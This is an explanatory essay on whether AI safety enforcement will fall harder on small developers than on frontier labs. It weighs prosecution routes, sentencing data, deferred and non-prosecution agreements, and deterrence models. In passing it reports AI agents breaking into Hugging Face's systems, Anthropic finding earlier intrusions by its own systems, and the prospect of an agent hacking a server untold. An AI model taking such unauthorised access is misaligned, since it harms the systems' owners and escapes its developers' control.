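# Will AI safety enforcement fall hardest on small developers and spare the frontier labs?

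## What would it mean for enforcement to fall hardest on small developers?

Governments enforce AI safety law much as they enforce any other law. Officials look for violations, choose which to pursue, and then either ask a court for a penalty or settle. In the United States, they can use new state statutes written for AI and much older laws on fraud, consumer protection, computer crime and injury. The companies they pursue range from frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to small developers, which are companies or groups that build, adapt or sell AI systems with far less money and computing power.

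A common prediction is that enforcement will fall mainly on small developers and mostly spare the frontier labs. Some people who make it reason from the leniency they see toward large companies. Marcus (2026), in *Can companies like OpenAI keep getting away with what they are doing?*, interviewed Zephyr Teachout, a Fordham law professor, who complained that too many people treat repeated evidence of lawbreaking as beyond the reach of current law. Teachout adds, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), that AI companies want a new regulator partly because new regimes are easier to control than old ones. Belshaw (2026), in *Big Tech & AI*, quotes the writer Matt Stoller's phrase "guilty until proven wealthy" for the general pattern.

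Other people start from the burden on the small. Axios (2026) reported startup founders' worry that fifty different sets of state rules could kill a small team before it reaches scale. A commentary piece, Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), accuses state legislators of building a moat around the very companies they meant to restrain. (Some of these critics have money at stake. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, make a similar case for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds startups.)

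These are different complaints. Teachout wants more enforcement, while the founders want fewer or simpler rules. The prediction runs together three claims:

1. Pursuit: for each violation they commit, small developers are more likely than frontier labs to face a case.
2. Punishment: once caught, small developers pay a heavier penalty for their size, or for the offence.
3. Compliance cost: obeying the rules eats up a larger share of a small developer's resources, even if nobody ever prosecutes one.

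Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The compliance-cost claim could hold even if regulators never brought a case. If an attorney general constantly sued frontier labs but settled each time for a tiny fraction of their annual revenue, that would undermine the pursuit claim and support the punishment claim.

### Three routes into court

Only the government can bring a criminal case. The Department of Justice prosecutes federal crimes, and local district attorneys prosecute most state ones. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge can't imprison a convicted company but can fine it or put it on probation, and it may lose the right to sell to the government. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, prosecutors must show that an employee or other agent of the company committed the crime within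 the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that this doctrine requires a human with a guilty mind, so when an AI agent breaks into a server without being told to, there may be nobody whose guilt can be attributed to the company.

A state attorney general can instead bring a civil case, where the state usually has to show only that a violation is more likely than not. The state typically asks for a civil penalty, which is money paid to the government without any conviction, or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Such cases often begin with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers made before any violation has been found. Alabama made such a request in August 2026, when it subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection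 law.

Enforcement can also come through private suits, in which a person or company that suffered harm seeks compensation. Most such claims rest on tort liability, the duty to pay for wrongful injury. Ordinarily, the victim must prove negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, so someone who stores toxic chemicals must pay for the harm if they leak, however good the tanks were. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports growing support for applying that rule to AI, but also a worry that it could curtail open-source development, where many small developers work.

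According to Slabe, damages move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can force a company to reform under supervision. A frontier lab might therefore pay large damages in private suits and still escape the criminal penalties that a small developer suffers.

### Two companies, one violation

Suppose two companies, Wren with 20 staff and Condor with 5,000, each sell an AI agent to other businesses. Each states in writing that outside experts tested its agent for safety. No outside expert did, and a senior manager at each company knew this and let the claim stand. Each agent then deletes one customer's records, costing that customer $1 million. Each company's false statement could support a fraud charge, a consumer-protection case or a private suit.

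The law can treat the two companies unequally before anyone investigates, because some statutes cover only one of them. AI safety statutes commonly apply to a "covered developer", meaning one above some threshold of computing power, training cost or revenue. Such a statute would probably bind Condor but not Wren, which would favour Wren. Appenzeller and Perault doubt that thresholds separate companies so reliably. If Wren built its agent by adapting a bigger company's model, a regulator might add the original training cost to Wren's own and put Wren over the threshold. Fraud law covers both companies regardless of these thresholds.

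Next, someone has to notice the violation. Condor has more employees who might talk, more journalists watching it, and customers who depend on it and would rather not sue. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face then formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers that a rational choice for a smaller company that relies on the wider industry. Wren's customer has no such reason to stay on good terms with Wren. But Wren may be so obscure that no official ever hears of it. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which company is more likely to be caught.

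Once prosecutors know about wrongdoing, they decide whether to charge the company. The Department of Justice gives its prosecutors eleven factors to weigh. Company size isn't one of them, but several are correlated with it. Condor can point to a compliance department, which Wren lacks. One guilty manager may be a third of Wren's management, which makes the wrongdoing look pervasive, but would be one among hundreds at Condor. Prosecutors may also consider the harm a conviction would do to innocent employees and shareholders, and Condor has far more of them. The factor most likely to count against Condor instead is past misconduct, since a bigger company has had more chances to acquire a record.

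A declination is a decision by prosecutors to drop a matter. The law firm memo *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Debevoise, 2026) explains that on March 10, 2026, the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all its corporate criminal cases that rewards companies for reporting themselves. Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* lists the conditions for a guaranteed declination: the company discloses the misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right, and no aggravating factors are present. Wren could meet these conditions too, but Condor is more likely to have a lawyer on staff who knows about the policy.

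Under the prosecutors' manual, a disclosure counts as voluntary only if the company had no prior duty to make it. If an AI safety statute requires Condor but not Wren to report incidents, Condor could therefore lose this credit, although some disclosures to other agencies may still qualify, according to Mondaq.

If prosecutors go ahead, the case can end without a trial in several ways. In a plea agreement, the company pleads guilty and the court convicts it. In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file charges, then drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set period. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps its promises.

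| Outcome | Do prosecutors file charges? | Does the company end up with a conviction? | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty verdict at trial | Yes | Yes | Serves the sentence the judge sets |
| Plea agreement | Yes | Yes | Admits guilt on negotiated terms |
| DPA | Yes | Not if it keeps its promises | Typically pays and reforms while the charges hang over it |
| NPA | No | Not if it keeps its promises | Typically pays and reforms under an agreement that usually stays out of court |
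| Declination | No | No | Sometimes gives up its profits from the offence |

The manual calls DPAs and NPAs a "third option" between indictment and declination, suited to cases where a conviction would significantly harm innocent people. That description fits Condor much better than Wren. Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that under the 2026 policy a company that narrowly misses a declination gets an NPA, while prosecutors keep their discretion over the form of the settlement for everyone else. So Condor could plausibly sign a DPA while Wren pleads guilty. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a critic's account, says that prosecutors usually drop any charges after two or three years if the company has kept to the agreement.

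What each company pays is where intuition goes most wrong, because on paper the federal sentencing guidelines are *harsher* on Condor. Every organisation starts with five points of blame under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Score* (2013), and a complicit manager adds more points the larger the organisation is. Wren gets one extra point, for a total of 6. Condor gets five, for a total of 10. The table of multipliers in Justia's *Determining the Fine* turns 6 points into 1.2 to 2.4 times a base amount and 10 points into 2 to 4 times. Take the customer's $1 million loss as the base, and leave aside any credit for cooperating:

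- Wren's fine falls between $1.2 million and $2.4 million.
- Condor's falls between $2 million and $4 million.

If Wren has a yearly revenue of $4 million, its fine is 30% to 60% of that, unless the court reduces it because Wren cannot pay. If Condor's revenue is $2 billion, its fine is 0.1% to 0.2%. Condor pays more in dollars for the offence but far less as a share of revenue, so anyone who makes the punishment claim has to say which measure they mean. Negotiation can also change which company pays more in dollars. Venable reports discounts of up to 50% for companies that cooperate and put things right, so Condor could pay $1 million with the full discount, less than Wren would pay with none.

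Having little money can also protect a developer from enforcement. If Wren has $100,000 in the bank and owes its customer $1 million, it is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it causes, and the $900,000 it can't pay does nothing to deter it.

After a settlement, someone may check whether the company does what it promised, usually an outsider called a monitor. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes companies hiring monitors at their own expense, with the monitors typically sending written reports to prosecutors. For Wren, the fees might exceed the fine. Condor can afford the fees but may never have to pay them, since Debevoise describes a continuing move away from monitors, and no monitors at all for companies that report themselves and cooperate fully. Without a monitor, the public would have only Condor's word that it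 had reformed.

The claim about compliance costs can hold even if no company breaks the law. Suppose Wren and Condor had both been honest and each paid $200,000 for the outside test. That would be $10,000 per employee at Wren and $40 at Condor. The gap shrinks if Wren's simpler product is cheaper to test, and it disappears if the law exempts Wren. It may also shrink over time. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. That would presumably reduce the cost of paperwork more than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

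### The missing denominator

Testing the pursuit claim requires knowing how many violations each group committed, not just how many cases the state brought. Suppose a state brings 90 cases against small developers and 10 against frontier labs. If the small developers committed 900 violations and the labs 100, the state pursued 10% of violations in both groups. If they committed 9,000 and 20, it pursued 1% of the small developers' violations and 50% of the labs'. If they committed 300 and 200, the rates are 30% and 5%, which fits the prediction.

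Real statistics have this problem and a few more. Of the 110 organisations in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* for fiscal 2025, 66% had fewer than 50 employees, but so do the great majority of American companies. A comparison per company is no better, because a company of 5,000 people has far more chances to break the law in a year than a company of 20. The commission also counts only convictions, so its figures would include Wren's guilty plea but not Condor's DPA. GAO counted DPAs and NPAs alongside prosecutions but left out cases that prosecutors declined, and no official record includes violations that nobody found.

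The gap is especially wide for AI because much of what the public knows about frontier labs' failures comes from the labs themselves. According to Slabe, Anthropic discovered three earlier intrusions by its own systems only when the Hugging Face breach prompted it to review its test runs. A small developer that ran similar tests but kept no logs would have no way to find such intrusions, so its record would look cleaner. It is also unclear how to count violations, since one flaw in a model with a hundred million users could count as one violation or a hundred million.

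The punishment claim is easier to test because it only requires comparing what companies of different sizes paid for similar offences. Even that comparison misleads if large companies' violations come to light only when they are unusually bad. The pursuit claim requires at least a rough estimate of how many violators went unpunished, which a regulator could get by inspecting randomly chosen developers.

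## Are large companies punished less when they break the law?

Most organisations that US federal courts convict are small, and large public companies that settle a criminal case have avoided a conviction about half the time. People who think the law goes easy on big business tend to cite both facts. The evidence on how cases end is fairly strong, but the evidence on who gets convicted is much weaker than it looks, because the same numbers support opposite conclusions depending on the denominator.

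The conviction figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which recorded the size of 108 of the 110 organisations that federal courts sentenced in fiscal 2025. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a report for the commission, gives the figures for the previous three decades.

| Fiscal year | Organisations sentenced | Fewer than 50 employees | 1,000 or more employees |
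|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2021 | 4,946 | 70.4% | 6.4% |
| 2023 | 113 | 75.7% | 11.7% |
| 2024 | 80 | 71.8% | 7.7% |
| 2025 | 110 | 65.7% | 19.4% |

The increase in the last column between 2024 and 2025 represents a change from 6 organisations to 21. With numbers this small, a few big cases could account for it.

### Convictions per company and per worker

Whether 66% is a high share depends on what share of American companies have fewer than 50 employees. *Facts & Data on Small Business and Entrepreneurship*, compiled by the SBE Council, a lobby group, cites Census figures showing that 89.0% of employers had fewer than 20 employees in 2019 and 98.1% had fewer than 100, so the share with fewer than 50 must lie in between. In Oregon it is 96%, according to *A Snapshot of Oregon Firms by Size Class* (Grimoldby, 2026).

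*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the federal Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, gives Census counts for 2022 of about 6.4 million employers, of which about 21,000 had 500 or more employees. Assume that 96% of employers nationally had fewer than 50 employees. In fiscal 2025, the courts sentenced 71 organisations of that size, or one for every 86,000 such firms. They sentenced 23 with 500 or more employees, or one for every 900. Large companies were therefore about 95 times as likely as small ones to be convicted. In 2024 they were about 36 times as likely.

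The exact ratio depends on some assumptions, but its direction doesn't:

- Any share between 89.0% and 98.1% gives a ratio between 88 and 97 for 2025.
- A different Census series, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026), has only 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees. Using it brings the ratio down to about 83. Adding the 30 million businesses that have no employees at all would push it above 500.
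- The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that 22% of the organisations sentenced in 2025 were outside the United States, and some of the large ones surely belong to that group. But even if 22 of the 23 were foreign, the one remaining American company would give large firms a conviction rate four times that of small ones.

Counting firms therefore reverses the first impression, but counting workers restores it. Counting workers allows for the extra chances a large company has to break the law. According to the SBE Council, companies with 500 or more employees had 53.6% of private-sector workers in 2018, while those with fewer than 50 had somewhere between 16.0% and 32.4%.

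| Measure, fiscal 2025 | Fewer than 50 employees | 500 or more employees | Which group do courts convict more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations sentenced | 71 | 23 | Small, by 3 to 1 |
| Convictions per 100,000 firms | About 1.2 | About 109 | Large, by about 95 to 1 |
| Share of convictions divided by share of workers | 2.0 to 4.1 | 0.4 | Small, by between 5 and 10 to 1 |

Testing the pursuit claim requires convictions per offence, which no row gives. On these figures, the average large company has roughly 500 to 1,000 times as many workers as the average small one. If it commits about 95 times as many crimes, courts are convicting the two groups at the same rate per crime. If crimes rise in line with headcount, small companies are convicted at a much higher rate per crime. If a large company commits only ten times as many crimes as a small one, large companies are convicted at a higher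 rate. Nobody knows which of these is true.

### How the cases end

One way around the missing denominator is to look only at companies that prosecutors have already caught and see which are convicted. Brandon Garrett, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, built a database for this, the Corporate Prosecution Registry, which covers plea agreements, deferred prosecution agreements and non-prosecution agreements with the federal government.

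In June 2017, the newsletter Corporate Crime Reporter published the registry's totals for the previous 25 years. Of the 2,678 settlements with private companies, most of them smaller, 2,394 (89%) were plea agreements, which result in a conviction. The share was 47% (164 of 350) for large public companies. "There is this inequality," Garrett told the newsletter, and he attributed part of it to big companies arguing that a guilty plea would do them unusual harm.

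Some private companies are very large, so a second, cruder check uses headcount instead of whether a company is public. Public Citizen, which campaigns for tougher enforcement against corporations, found that 10 of the 14 companies that got a DPA or NPA in fiscal 2023 had at least 5,000 employees, according to a press release carried by Common Dreams (2024). The U.S. Sentencing Commission's percentages for that year imply that courts convicted about a dozen organisations with 1,000 or more employees and around 80 with fewer than 50. In the two sources combined, at least 10 of some 22 large companies avoided conviction (about 45%), compared with at most 4 of some 84 small ones (about 5%). That split is close to the registry's, though it comes from a different source and a later year.

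The registry is missing some agreements. Garrett suspects that prosecutors and companies have kept some NPAs secret, and his university's First Amendment clinic had to sue the government to obtain several dozen unreleased ones. It's unclear how the hidden agreements would change the comparison. Expensive lawyers are presumably better at keeping a deal quiet, which would mean the registry understates the leniency toward large companies. But Garrett also thinks the press reports nearly every deal with a public company, and in that case most of the hidden ones belong to private companies and the true gap is smaller.

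Newer tallies don't sort companies by size, but one finding runs against the idea that large companies are punished less. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) lists eight settlements since 2022 with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more, all of which involved a plea agreement. Between 2009 and 2020, the firm, which defends companies in these cases, found six deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with criminal penalties on that scale. So the biggest settlements, where a frontier lab's would fall, have recently come with a guilty plea. But eight cases are few, and a settlement can count as involving a plea when a subsidiary is convicted and its parent is not.

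### Different crimes and different conduct

Large and small companies may commit different crimes and behave differently once someone finds out, which could explain the gap of 42 percentage points in plea rates without any favouritism.

Foreign bribery cases seem to explain only a small part of the gap in plea rates. Foreign bribery is mostly a crime of multinationals, and prosecutors usually settle it without a plea. The registry had 91 foreign-bribery settlements with public companies, and only 26 were plea agreements, four of them with American companies. Without those 91 cases, 138 of the remaining 259 settlements with public companies, or 53%, were plea agreements. That is six points higher than with them included, but still far below 89%.

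Whether a case involves fraud matters more to how it is resolved. Gibson Dunn counted 331 corporate resolutions from 2022 to 2025, including declinations that the Justice Department made public. Companies pleaded guilty in 55 of the 100 fraud cases (55%) and 193 of the other 231 (84%). Environmental cases make up a large part of the non-fraud group and accounted for 35% of all guilty pleas. As an extreme case, if every public company had committed fraud and every private company something else, the guilty-plea rate would be 29 points lower for public companies even if prosecutors ignored size.

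The type of crime could plausibly explain a good part of the 42 points, but probably not all of it, even allowing for the two datasets' different years and definitions. Fraud cases may also end in fewer guilty pleas because so many of the defendants are large, in which case some of the apparent effect of crime type is really an effect of company size.

Only 1.5% of the organisations that courts sentenced between 1992 and 2021 got the full reduction for reporting the offence before an investigation began, according to Grilli and colleagues. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found none among the 36 organisations whose fines courts set under the guidelines in fiscal 2025. One reason is that companies that report themselves tend not to be convicted. Gibson Dunn found six resolutions in 2025 that cited a voluntary disclosure, and at least five of them were declinations or non-prosecution agreements.

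If large companies report themselves more often, they earn some of their leniency under rules that are open to everyone. They could also earn some by having compliance programmes. Of the organisations sentenced over those three decades, 89.6% had no such programme, perhaps because the programmes prevent crime, because they make prosecutors more willing to accept a DPA, or merely because small companies rarely have one. Cooperation alone seems to help less. Of those 36 organisations in 2025, 15 had cooperated with the investigation and were still convicted.

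Such rules still favour companies that can afford a compliance department, so treatment is not fully equal. But a prosecutor who spares Condor and convicts Wren may be following the policy exactly as written, and the complaint is then about the policy rather than the prosecutor.

### Is a deal a lighter punishment?

Garrett set out his findings in *Too Big to Jail* (2014), which argues that prosecutors are too lenient with corporations. Richard McAdams, a University of Chicago law professor, praises Garrett's data but disputes what he infers from them in a review, *How Should Prosecutors Punish Corporate Criminals?* McAdams argues that if nobody knows how much corporate crime there is, nobody knows a company's chance of getting caught, and without knowing that chance, it seems impossible to say what penalty would be severe enough.

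McAdams also thinks Garrett focuses too narrowly on criminal fines. When the German engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty over a long-running bribery scheme, it paid $450 million to the Justice Department, $350 million to the US securities regulator and $800 million to prosecutors in Munich, so the American criminal fine was 28% of the total. Prosecutors may also get something in exchange for giving up a conviction. The accounting firm KPMG avoided a conviction over fraudulent tax shelters by signing a DPA, under which it paid $456 million, accepted a monitor and permanently closed its private tax practice. Judges rarely impose anything so intrusive on convicted companies. We can't show that the government got a bad deal without knowing what it would have got otherwise.

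McAdams's argument is a good objection to the claim that penalties are too low, but a weaker one to the claim that they are unequal. We can see that one group of companies gets convicted of fraud and another doesn't, even if we don't know the right punishment for it. The argument does show that a conviction is a poor measure of how much a punishment hurts, and that a proper comparison would add up everything each company paid.

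Published statistics don't show whether small companies pay more for their size, because the U.S. Sentencing Commission doesn't report fines as a share of revenue. For fiscal 2025, it reports a median fine of $500,000 and an average of $38.3 million, which means that a handful of huge fines make up most of the money. Courts did reduce the fine in 23 of the 110 cases because the organisation couldn't pay it in full. Over a longer period, 17.6% of the organisations were already defunct when they were sentenced, so they presumably couldn't be made to pay.

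### Fewer cases for everyone

Federal convictions of companies fell from 304 in fiscal 2000 to 80 in fiscal 2024, the lowest figure in three decades, according to the Public Citizen study *Federal Data Shows Steep DOJ Enforcement Drop in Fiscal Year 2024* (Claypool, 2025). Deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements rose from 2 to 17 over the same period, peaking at 73 in 2015. These agreements made up under 1% of cases in Bill Clinton's second term, 24% in Donald Trump's first term and 16% under Joe Biden.

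Public Citizen takes a clear position on these settlements, calling them "leniency agreements". But Claypool takes the data on convictions from the Sentencing Commission and the data on settlements from Violation Tracker, a public database, so the numbers are hard to dismiss as advocacy.

The commission's count rose again to 110 in fiscal 2025, and the increase came disproportionately from large organisations. Twenty-one had 1,000 or more employees, about twice the yearly average for 1992 to 2021, even though total convictions were a third below average. This counts against the view that only large companies have benefited from the decline in prosecutions.

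Recent years are hard to interpret because the counts differ widely. For calendar 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn counted 8 deferred prosecution agreements and 6 non-prosecution agreements. *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review*, from the law firm Paul Weiss, counted 3 and 5, along with only 21 guilty pleas. The commission, whose fiscal year ends in September, recorded 101. A change of ten or twenty cases from one year to the next therefore means little unless the same source counted both years.

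With that caution, enforcement in 2026 looks lenient. By July, 12 companies had pleaded guilty and at least six had signed DPAs, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by Common Dreams (2026). The Chinese technology company Alibaba and a US bank, EagleBank, got NPAs, and prosecutors charged no individuals in either case, although they thought executives or managers had been involved. The aircraft maker Boeing was about to plead guilty to misleading air-safety regulators until the Justice Department dropped the charges in 2025 and accepted an NPA and a $243 million fine. But the department's Fraud Section also indicted three companies that year, its first corporate indictments in 15 years, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year in Review*.

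### Comparing like with like

Some of the recent leniency may have more to do with political ties than with size. Public Citizen has counted more than 170 corporations against which the second Trump administration has cancelled or frozen enforcement, Common Dreams reports. An earlier edition of that tally (Public Citizen, 2026) identified 31 companies that had donated to the president's inauguration or White House ballroom, and 12 that had hired lobbyists close to the administration. These counts are suggestive, but to know whether donating helped, we would also need to know how many of the companies whose cases went ahead had donated.

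*Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (Correia, 2014) measured companies' political connections by their long-term political contributions and lobbying spending. Connected companies were less likely to face an action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets through civil cases, and they got lower penalties when they did face one. Large companies can more easily afford such connections, so size could lead to leniency in this way. But this isn't evidence that size does so by itself, and connected companies may simply have better lawyers.

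Stavros Gadinis tested the effect of firm size more directly in *The SEC and the Financial Industry* (2012). Gadinis compared how the SEC treated large and small broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, in cases from before the 2008 financial crisis. For the same type of violation and similar harm to investors, people at big firms were less likely to be banned from the industry. The SEC was also more likely to pursue a big firm without naming any individual, and to use its own administrative proceedings instead of going to court.

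That is much closer to the comparison between Wren and Condor than any count of convictions. One innocent explanation is still possible. At a small broker, the person who broke the rules often runs the firm, while at a large one the blame may be spread over so many people that no single person deserves a ban.

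## Why would a prosecutor hold back against a large company?

A prosecutor may hold back because the penalty that would deter a large company would also hurt innocent people, or because the case would be slow, expensive and hard to prove without the company's help. How much this matters depends on how large a penalty is needed to deter the company.

### The deterrence condition

A company that cares only about money breaks the law when it expects to profit. To deter it, the chance of punishment times the penalty must at least equal the gain:

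*chance of punishment × penalty ≥ gain*

If an offence earns $1 million and prosecutors punish one offender in ten, the penalty has to be at least $10 million to deter the offence. The economist Gary Becker, who began the economic analysis of crime in 1968, pointed out that a government can trade the chance of punishment against the size of the penalty. Investigations use up resources while a fine only transfers money, so under certain assumptions the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

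That policy requires fines that can rise as far as necessary. In practice there is a penalty ceiling, the largest penalty an enforcer can credibly impose on a company, whatever the law allows. The condition then becomes:

*chance of punishment × the smaller of the legal penalty and the ceiling ≥ gain*

Raising the legal penalty achieves nothing once it exceeds what prosecutors can credibly threaten. A government would like every company to believe that lawbreaking means ruin, but once the crime has happened, ruining the company would destroy jobs and undo none of the harm. A company that foresees this will ignore the threat. A company is too big to jail if it is so important that prosecutors cannot credibly threaten the penalty its offence calls for.

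Nick Werle (2019), in *Prosecuting Corporate Crime when Firms Are Too Big to Jail*, gives the example of a global bank that the government has already bailed out once. Its managers are thinking of helping clients evade taxes and launder drug money. They expect to make $500 million and see a 10% chance of prosecution, so it would take a $5 billion fine to make the scheme unprofitable. But they know that regulators believe a fine of $2 billion or more would endanger the financial system. The expected fine is therefore at most 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, which leaves an expected profit of at least $300 million.

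If the penalty can't exceed $2 billion, the government would have to raise the chance of punishment to 25% to deter this scheme. At 10%, it can still deter any crime that earns the bank less than $200 million, so being too big to jail protects a company only when its crimes are very profitable.

### Werle's model

Werle turns this reasoning into a formal model, adapted from one by the economist Nuno Garoupa. It has three players: a government that wants to maximise social welfare, a firm that wants profit, and a manager who wants money and dislikes effort and punishment. They move in order:

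1. The government announces how likely it is to catch a crime, what it will fine the firm, and what fine or prison term it will impose on the manager. It can't collect more from the manager than the manager owns, or more from a too-big-to-jail firm than the ceiling.
2. The firm offers the manager a wage plus a share of revenue. It also decides how much to spend on a compliance department that would report crimes to the government.
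3. The manager divides their effort between honest work and illegal work. Illegal work brings in revenue for the firm and a private benefit, such as a kickback, for the manager. The more of it the manager does, the likelier a crime becomes, though luck also plays a part.

In this model, the government wants the firm and the manager to bear the full harm of the crime between them, instead of merely losing what they gained. Their combined penalties must equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. If the government uses only fines, it fails whenever

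*ceiling + manager's wealth < harm ÷ chance of punishment*

The ceiling doesn't limit the use of prison. Werle concludes that the government can't fully deter the worst crimes at a too-big-to-jail firm without a credible threat to imprison managers, or to impose some other penalty on them that money can't cover. Werle thinks a short sentence would usually be enough, because much of the suffering comes at the start, from the stigma and the disruption to family life.

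This seems optimistic if we take the formula literally. Suppose the bank's scheme does $500 million of harm and its manager owns $50 million. Ignoring what prison costs society, the penalties must total $5 billion, but fines can provide only $2.05 billion. Prison would have to feel as bad to the manager as losing the other $2.95 billion. This amount is large because the firm in the model can pay its manager to accept the risk. Real boards would struggle to write that contract, so in practice prison may only need to outweigh the manager's own reward. For a $10 million bonus and a 10% chance of conviction, prison would have to feel as bad as losing $100 million, which is more plausible.

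Either way, managers have to expect prosecution, but most have had little reason to. Prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of 306 corporate settlements between 2001 and 2014, according to a count by Garrett that Werle cites.

The ceiling also discourages companies from cooperating. Suppose the law sets a $5 billion fine and offers half off to a bank that reports itself. Half of $5 billion is still above the ceiling, so the bank pays $2 billion whether it reports itself or gets caught. Since keeping quiet costs an expected $200 million and reporting costs $2 billion for certain, the bank has no financial reason to look for crimes, let alone report them. Harsher penalties for managers make reporting even less attractive in the model, because the firm bears part of that cost through their pay.

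Some of this applies to companies of any size. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, a company needs a discount of more than 90% on its penalty before reporting itself costs less than staying silent. The Justice Department's 2026 policy promises to drop some cases entirely when a company reports itself, but even that might not persuade Werle's bank. If the bank had to hand over its $500 million profit in return, it would break even, whereas staying silent would earn it an expected $300 million.

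Werle doesn't estimate any real company's ceiling, and the model leaves out lost customers and private lawsuits, which would make crime less profitable. Its conclusions apply to companies whose ceilings are low compared with what they can earn from crime, and how many such companies exist is an empirical question.

### The ceiling on a small company

Small companies also have a penalty ceiling, roughly equal to what they own. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. Wealthy companies can have the same problem. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

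How much this weakens deterrence depends on the liability rule. Suppose Wren, the 20-person developer, has $100,000 and sells an agent with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm. An $8,000 safety check would cut that chance to 5%, preventing an expected $50,000 of harm, so Wren ought to pay for it. Under strict liability, though, the check only reduces Wren's own expected loss from $10,000 to $5,000, so Wren skips it. Under negligence, the check saves Wren the full $10,000 if courts count it as reasonable care, so Wren buys it. If Wren had only $50,000, it would skip the check under either rule.

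Insurance could cover the losses that a company like Wren could never pay, but Wren has little reason to buy it, because about nine-tenths of the premium on a $1 million policy would go toward those losses. Shavell (2005) again modelled individuals, and expected many of the conclusions, though not all, to apply to firms.

The table puts Wren and Werle's bank on either side of an invented mid-sized company. Each of them faces a 10% chance of punishment.

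| | Wren | Mid-sized company | Werle's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the offence | $50,000 | $5 million | $500 million |
| Fine needed to deter it | $500,000 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Penalty ceiling | $100,000 | $200 million | $2 billion |
| What sets the ceiling | Its assets | Its assets | Fear of a financial crisis |
| Expected fine | $10,000 | $5 million | $200 million |
| Expected profit from the offence | $40,000 | $0 | $300 million |

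Fines deter only the mid-sized company, which has enough money to pay the right fine and wouldn't be bailed out if it couldn't. Raising the legal maximum would not deter a small company that can't pay or a large one that would be bailed out.

The penalties deter neither Wren nor the bank, but Wren loses everything if caught, while the bank, as Werle points out, survives its punishment as a sound business. Judged by the penalties alone, the law looks harsh on small companies and lenient on large ones, yet both companies have an incentive to break it. Wren's incentive is probably weaker than it appears from the table, since its owners would also lose their livelihoods and could go to prison. Shavell, like Werle, sees prison as a way to deter people who have too little money at stake.

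### Other reasons to settle

Concern for bystanders applies well beyond banks. Prosecutors have been reluctant to indict any of the four remaining big accounting firms because securities markets depend on them. Convicting a defence contractor can bar it from work the government needs done. Werle therefore treats "too big to jail" as a measure of political and economic power, not a fixed list of companies. Frontier labs could conceivably come to qualify. Werle also finds it inconsistent that prosecutors have no formal mechanism for limiting the harm to innocent relatives when an ordinary person is convicted.

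A large company can also spend far more on its defence. According to McAdams, Siemens spent $500 million investigating its own bribery and $800 million on lawyers, which together came close to the $1.6 billion it paid in penalties. A prosecutor may reasonably prefer to settle with such a company, because a settlement is predictable and, unlike a conviction at trial, can't be reversed on appeal.

Critics add that many prosecutors hope to work for corporate law firms later and don't want to offend future clients. Werle doubts that this explains much, because taking an executive to trial may look better on a lawyer's record than signing a settlement. But as trials become rarer, firms may come to value settlement experience more.

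Large companies also control much of the evidence. Prosecutors often rely on a company's internal investigation to collect documents and interview employees, and the company chooses and pays the investigators, subject to the prosecutors' approval. The company can hand over what the government already knows and withhold the rest. In 2012 the British bank Standard Chartered signed a deferred prosecution agreement over breaches of US sanctions. Two years later, prosecutors reopened the case to check whether the bank's investigation had left anything out. The bank accepted a three-year extension of the agreement and paid nothing more.

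Werle argues that a small company may be indicted if it resists significantly, and gives the example of Abacus, a tiny savings bank that was prosecuted for fraud. One pair of cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference in incentives is plausible because prosecutors can still make things much worse for a small company that obstructs them.

### Arthur Andersen

Much of the fear of convicting large companies goes back to Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms in the United States. Andersen's staff shredded documents about its audit client Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The SEC then barred it from auditing public companies, which had been its main business, and by August it had closed in the United States. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008)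 reports that 28,000 American employees lost their jobs.

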